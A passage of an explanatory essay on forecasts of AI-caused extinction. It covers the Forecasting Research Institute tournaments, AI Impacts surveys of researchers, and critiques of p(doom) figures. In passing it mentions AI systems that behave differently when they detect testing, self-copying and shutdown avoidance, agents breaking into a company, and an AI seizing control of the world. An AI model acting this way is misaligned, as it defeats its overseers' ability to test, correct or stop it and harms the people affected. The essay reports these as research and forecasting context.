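Pinker also argues in his letter that predictions of doom don't help with the dangers he considers real. According to IT之家, he recommends careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. The magazine goes further in its summary of the letter, saying that "doomerism may be counterproductive."

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that people who think humanity is finished may see no reason to give anything up to save it. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes his evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the world's future looks grim, so we should concentrate on looking after ourselves and those we love.

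Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran that survey, published the rest of the results in 2015. About half of their respondents agreed with the gloomy statement, but almost 80% agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future, which means many people agreed with both. A survey taken at one moment can't show that hearing about doom makes anyone selfish, since people who are already pessimistic may be more likely to believe in doom. Pinker may be right about fatalism, but this survey gives at least as much support to the view that frightened people want something done.

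Korman complains more narrowly that the laboratories' fixation on a future "machine god" is making ordinary security worse. This resembles the Distraction Argument but applies to engineers instead of the public. It is more plausible for engineers, because a company has a limited number of security staff. Mounk mentions a stranger possibility. AI models learn from text that includes many stories about machines taking over the world, and some people suspect that the models may pick up the behaviour from these stories. If so, AI 2027 and Pinker's essay, which opens by quoting the massacre, would both have added to the problem.

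Robbins finds that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, but not to ban it outright. Their remaining disagreement over policy is mostly about speed. Pinker trusts the method that made aircraft and power tools safe, in which engineers test a product, learn from its failures and improve it. Alexander wants an international slowdown because he doubts this method will catch up before a failure is too big to learn from. Pinker's method is the right one for AI systems that people can still switch off, and the work after July was an example of it. It is unclear whether the method can also work for a system that detects that it is being tested and would otherwise behave differently, a problem engineers have never faced with aircraft.

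## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys on extinction

Pinker's complaint about moods expressed as precise numbers applies most obviously to an estimate that one person makes up alone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to improve on such estimates by bringing together 169 people, paying them for good work, and having them argue with one another from June to October.

About half of the participants in this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers first identified superforecasters by recruiting thousands of volunteers to answer questions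 set by an American intelligence research agency and picking out the most accurate 2% each year. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within two years, far sooner than 2100.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, before FRI mixed the teams. In the final stage, each team read another team's forecasts and reasons. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

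Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. FRI therefore paid participants for accuracy on short-run questions, for written reasons that persuaded other people, and for predicting other participants' forecasts about the distant future, which FRI calls "reciprocal scoring". The hope is that someone who can predict the forecasts of other careful people probably understands the subject. But if most participants make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasts that repeat it.

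These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) |

"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. If an AI system took permanent control of the world but kept a million people alive, the outcome would therefore be an existential catastrophe that did not count as extinction.

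The superforecasters thought AI about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (2.13% compared with 4%). But their estimate for extinction was nearly a fifth of their estimate for catastrophe in the case of AI, and about a fiftieth in the case of nuclear weapons. People in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI might go looking for them, as Astral Codex Ten suggests.

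### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their forecasts much, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not soon be embarrassed by the result. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

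Participants have given more mundane reasons. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another recalled a forecast that fewer than 100 people would ever be born in the future. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He met many colleagues who thought recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

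Doubts about whether AGI will arrive don't explain the whole gap between the superforecasters and the AI specialists. After the tournament, FRI asked people to forecast extinction by 2100 again, this time assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had earlier given for extinction by AI. The AI specialists' forecast rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure. The superforecasters' increase may partly reflect a change in the question, because the new one covered extinction from any cause, for which the superforecasters' median in the tournament was already 1%.

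### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller adversarial collaboration on AI alone. Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. FRI recruited the concerned participants through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, so they represent worried specialists rather than AI specialists in general.

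The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many people who changed their forecasts said that the project's arguments weren't the reason. FRI found that each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding didn't explain their continued disagreement.

FRI asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that, on average, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

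That is a small share, but there is a mathematical reason not to expect a large one. As with Lifland's changing dates, forecasters should already have made any revision they can foresee, so the two sides can expect to converge only if they disagree about what the evidence will be. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities. She would go up to 26% if it did and down to 11% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.12% thinks the chance is 20%, and would go up to 0.4% or down to 0.05%. If METR finds nothing, the gap shrinks from about 20 points to 11. If METR finds the abilities, the gap grows to nearly 26 points, even though the sceptic has more than tripled his estimate. (All these numbers are invented.)

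The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about whether alignment research was working. Theory seldom persuaded the sceptics, but they said they would respond to lethal new technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power. OpenAI's agents broke into a company in July 2026, which came closer to such a demonstration than anything known in 2023. However, breaking into a company is much easier than continuing to operate while people try to shut the agents down.

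### 2045 or 2450

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics and the concerned group nearly agreed about the next thousand years, giving a 30% and a 40% chance respectively that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. These outcomes are much broader than the catastrophe they had forecast for 2100. Matthews (2024), a journalist at Vox, explains that the 2100 forecast covered extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.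 Someone who expected humans to lose control of their future to AI but remain numerous and prosperous could therefore give a very low figure for 2100.

Apart from timing, the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

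*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern among people who had never debated each other. It used language models to break down arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The speakers differed mostly over forecasts and what causes what, and much less over values or present facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about today's technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence can in principle settle such disagreements, but much of it may arrive too late to be useful.

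### The olympiad gold medal

Some evidence has already arrived. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 short-, medium- and long-run questions had resolved. One was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to this result and to the scores AI achieved on three standard tests:

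| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (a broad exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The specialists gave the olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities in each column raises that ratio to about 65 for all four results together, but this is valid only if the results are independent. They aren't, because AI that improves quickly at one kind of mathematics will probably improve at another, and a single error about the general pace of progress could explain all four.

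Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The specialists were even more over-optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Neither group's individual members beat a simple extrapolation of the existing trend. People's accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their estimates of existential risk, so the results don't show that either group is better at judging the risk of extinction.

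Early results are also biased against people who expect slow progress, because someone who thinks a milestone is ten years away can be proved wrong tomorrow, while someone who wrongly expects AGI in 2035 can't be proved wrong until then.

Underestimating AI capabilities is, on its own, a weak reason to reject a forecaster's low estimate of extinction risk. The sceptics in the 2023 project already gave a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100. Raising that to certainty, with everything else unchanged, would raise their extinction estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. They were sceptical mainly about what such systems would do and what people would let them do, and an AI winning an olympiad medal is no evidence about either.

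A better argument is that the sceptics' estimate for this century is so low partly because they didn't expect AI to become the main force in the world until 2450. They assumed that the world would change slowly, as it usually does, and that assumption failed when they forecast AI test scores. If the same events came 350 years sooner, some of the 30% probability they gave to bad outcomes over the next millennium would fall before 2100. Many of those outcomes leave most people alive, so only part of the 30% would count as existential catastrophe. But moving even a hundredth of it into this century as existential catastrophe would add 0.3 percentage points and more than triple their estimate. A sceptic can reply that the same assumption has worked well on most other subjects, and that test scores rise much faster than power changes hands.

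Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from superforecasters. FRI counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and an unconditional median somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is for AI that can do AI research, which is a much narrower ability.

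### What thousands of AI researchers say

A survey can reach far more people than a tournament, but respondents spend minutes on it rather than months. AI Impacts, the group Katja Grace leads, has polled AI researchers several times since 2016. In 2023 it invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part.

When AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. It asked other respondents for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The two figures are inconsistent if taken literally, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. AI Impacts had found the same inconsistency in 2022. Most people give round numbers. If about half of each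 group says 5% or less and the rest say 10% or more, a few respondents can make one group's median 5% and the other's 10%.

The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. For extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years, the median was 5% but the mean was 14.4%. Nine imaginary researchers who answered 0.01, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60% would have a median of 5% and a mean of about 15%. Nine who all answered 5% would have the same median, even though they agreed completely. Someone who thought that one of the first nine was right, but had no idea which, should use the mean of about 15%. But that mean depends heavily on the highest answer, and would fall below 10% without it.

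Public opinion is similarly spread out. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%. Sceptics and campaigners could therefore both cite the survey accurately while giving very different figures.

Who chooses to reply can also bias a survey's results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the 2023 response rate as 15%, and compares it favourably with the 4% of another recent survey of researchers. Roughly 40 to 50% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Taking the lower figure, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if no non-respondents agreed, to 91%, if they all did. Neither extreme is at all likely, and AI Impacts took steps to reduce the bias, but a large sample doesn't remove it.

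Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objections to the survey and points to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. This connection is a good reason to examine the survey's questions closely, but it doesn't show which way the answers would have changed if someone else had run the survey.

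### One in thirty million

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the answer format. As part of the tournament project, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates who were neither specialists nor superforecasters. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI before 2100. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample example probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

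Hardly anyone can have changed their mind that much about AI. People who consider something very unlikely but not impossible seem to pick a number that looks small in the format they are given. An estimate of 1 or 2% looks small on a scale of 0 to 100, but very large next to the odds of being killed by lightning. Because FRI changed both the format and the examples, we can't tell from the survey how much each contributed. Answers also vary for reasons other than format. Spencer Greenberg, who runs online studies of reasoning, asked two samples of more than 200 people an identically worded question about human extinction and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%.

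Specialists and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, and one FRI employee guessed that the format would affect them less. Nobody had tested this at the time, and even a much smaller effect could account for the whole difference between 0.38% and 3%, which is only a factor of eight. Earlier estimates may also have influenced the participants. FRI's background material on AI listed seven, four of which were exactly 5%, and one participant thought that people had been reluctant to look more alarmed than Toby Ord or Joseph Carlsmith, whose probabilities multiplied to about 5%. The list may have affected the specialists' final median of 3%, but the superforecasters saw it too and ended up far below 5%.

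### Whom to believe

The case for trusting superforecasters is that they have been right before and had little at stake. They could read everything the specialists wrote, and they are practised at combining other people's knowledge. Extinction by AI would also involve some struggle between AI systems and governments, armies and companies, and machine learning specialists have no special insight into how people behave in a crisis.

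Specialists may have entered the field because they were already worried about AI, rather than becoming worried through what they learned. Someone who dismisses AI risk is unlikely to spend a career publishing on it. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This suggests that temperament or general outlook has some effect on the estimates, since knowing about neural networks is little help in judging the risk from viruses.

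There is a strong case for trusting specialists on questions about the technology itself. Superforecasters do well in politics partly because elections and wars have happened many times before, but they have no such record to draw on for superintelligence. The specialists were also clearly better at predicting AI progress. But the tournament's "AI experts" weren't necessarily people who build AI. McCluskey didn't notice anyone in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he met.

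Not all good forecasters agree with the superforecasters. In the summer of 2022, the estimate for an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 6%, compared with about 2% among the tournament's superforecasters. A year later, the Metaculus estimate had risen to 15%. The site is popular with people who already worry about existential risk, so it also has a selection problem.

Alexander found the tournament uncomfortable because most of his usual reasons for disagreeing with experts did not apply to it. He lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20 and 25%, and joked that, like the participants, he was refusing to defer to people who disagreed with him. Reading McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments had made him less willing to move towards their view. It is reasonable to judge experts by their arguments when we can examine those arguments, provided we are equally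 strict with the experts we like.

A reader with no view of her own could reasonably average the two medians, which gives about a 1.7% chance of extinction by AI this century. Her estimate for existential catastrophe should be higher, because it also includes catastrophes that leave survivors disempowered. The average is a compromise between two groups that failed to persuade each other, so it should be treated as a rough figure.

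### Do such probabilities mean anything?

Some critics would reject both the individual forecasts and their average. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of many similar houses, and a physicist can sometimes calculate a probability from a well-tested theory. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a record of similar cases nor such a theory, so on this view they are expressing feelings as numbers that are too precise.

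The outcome will hardly help to settle which forecasts were better. If humanity reaches 2100, a forecaster who gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction will have assigned 97% to what happened, and one who said 0.38% will have assigned 99.62%. Survival would therefore favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03. Extinction would be stronger evidence, favouring the higher forecast by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be alive to use it.

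Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, argued in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that without a set of probabilities to refer to, people in a complicated policy debate find it much harder to discuss where they disagree. FRI's work supports this. Two people who both call extinction by AI "unlikely" may hold probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, and FRI could not have found that sceptics and worried specialists nearly agree about the next thousand years without asking them for numbers.

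Inconsistencies are easier to spot when people state their beliefs as numbers. Some of the tournament's participants gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, a mistake that "fairly likely" would have concealed. A p(doom) can therefore be a useful summary of what someone believes, and we can check it against their other beliefs, even though it isn't a measurement of the world. But the experiment with odds suggests that many people have no stable belief to summarise, so it would be worth asking for anyone's figure again in another format before relying on it.

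A rough figure may be enough for some decisions. FRI asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Both superforecasters and specialists gave the largest share to AI. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second, but only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these threats.
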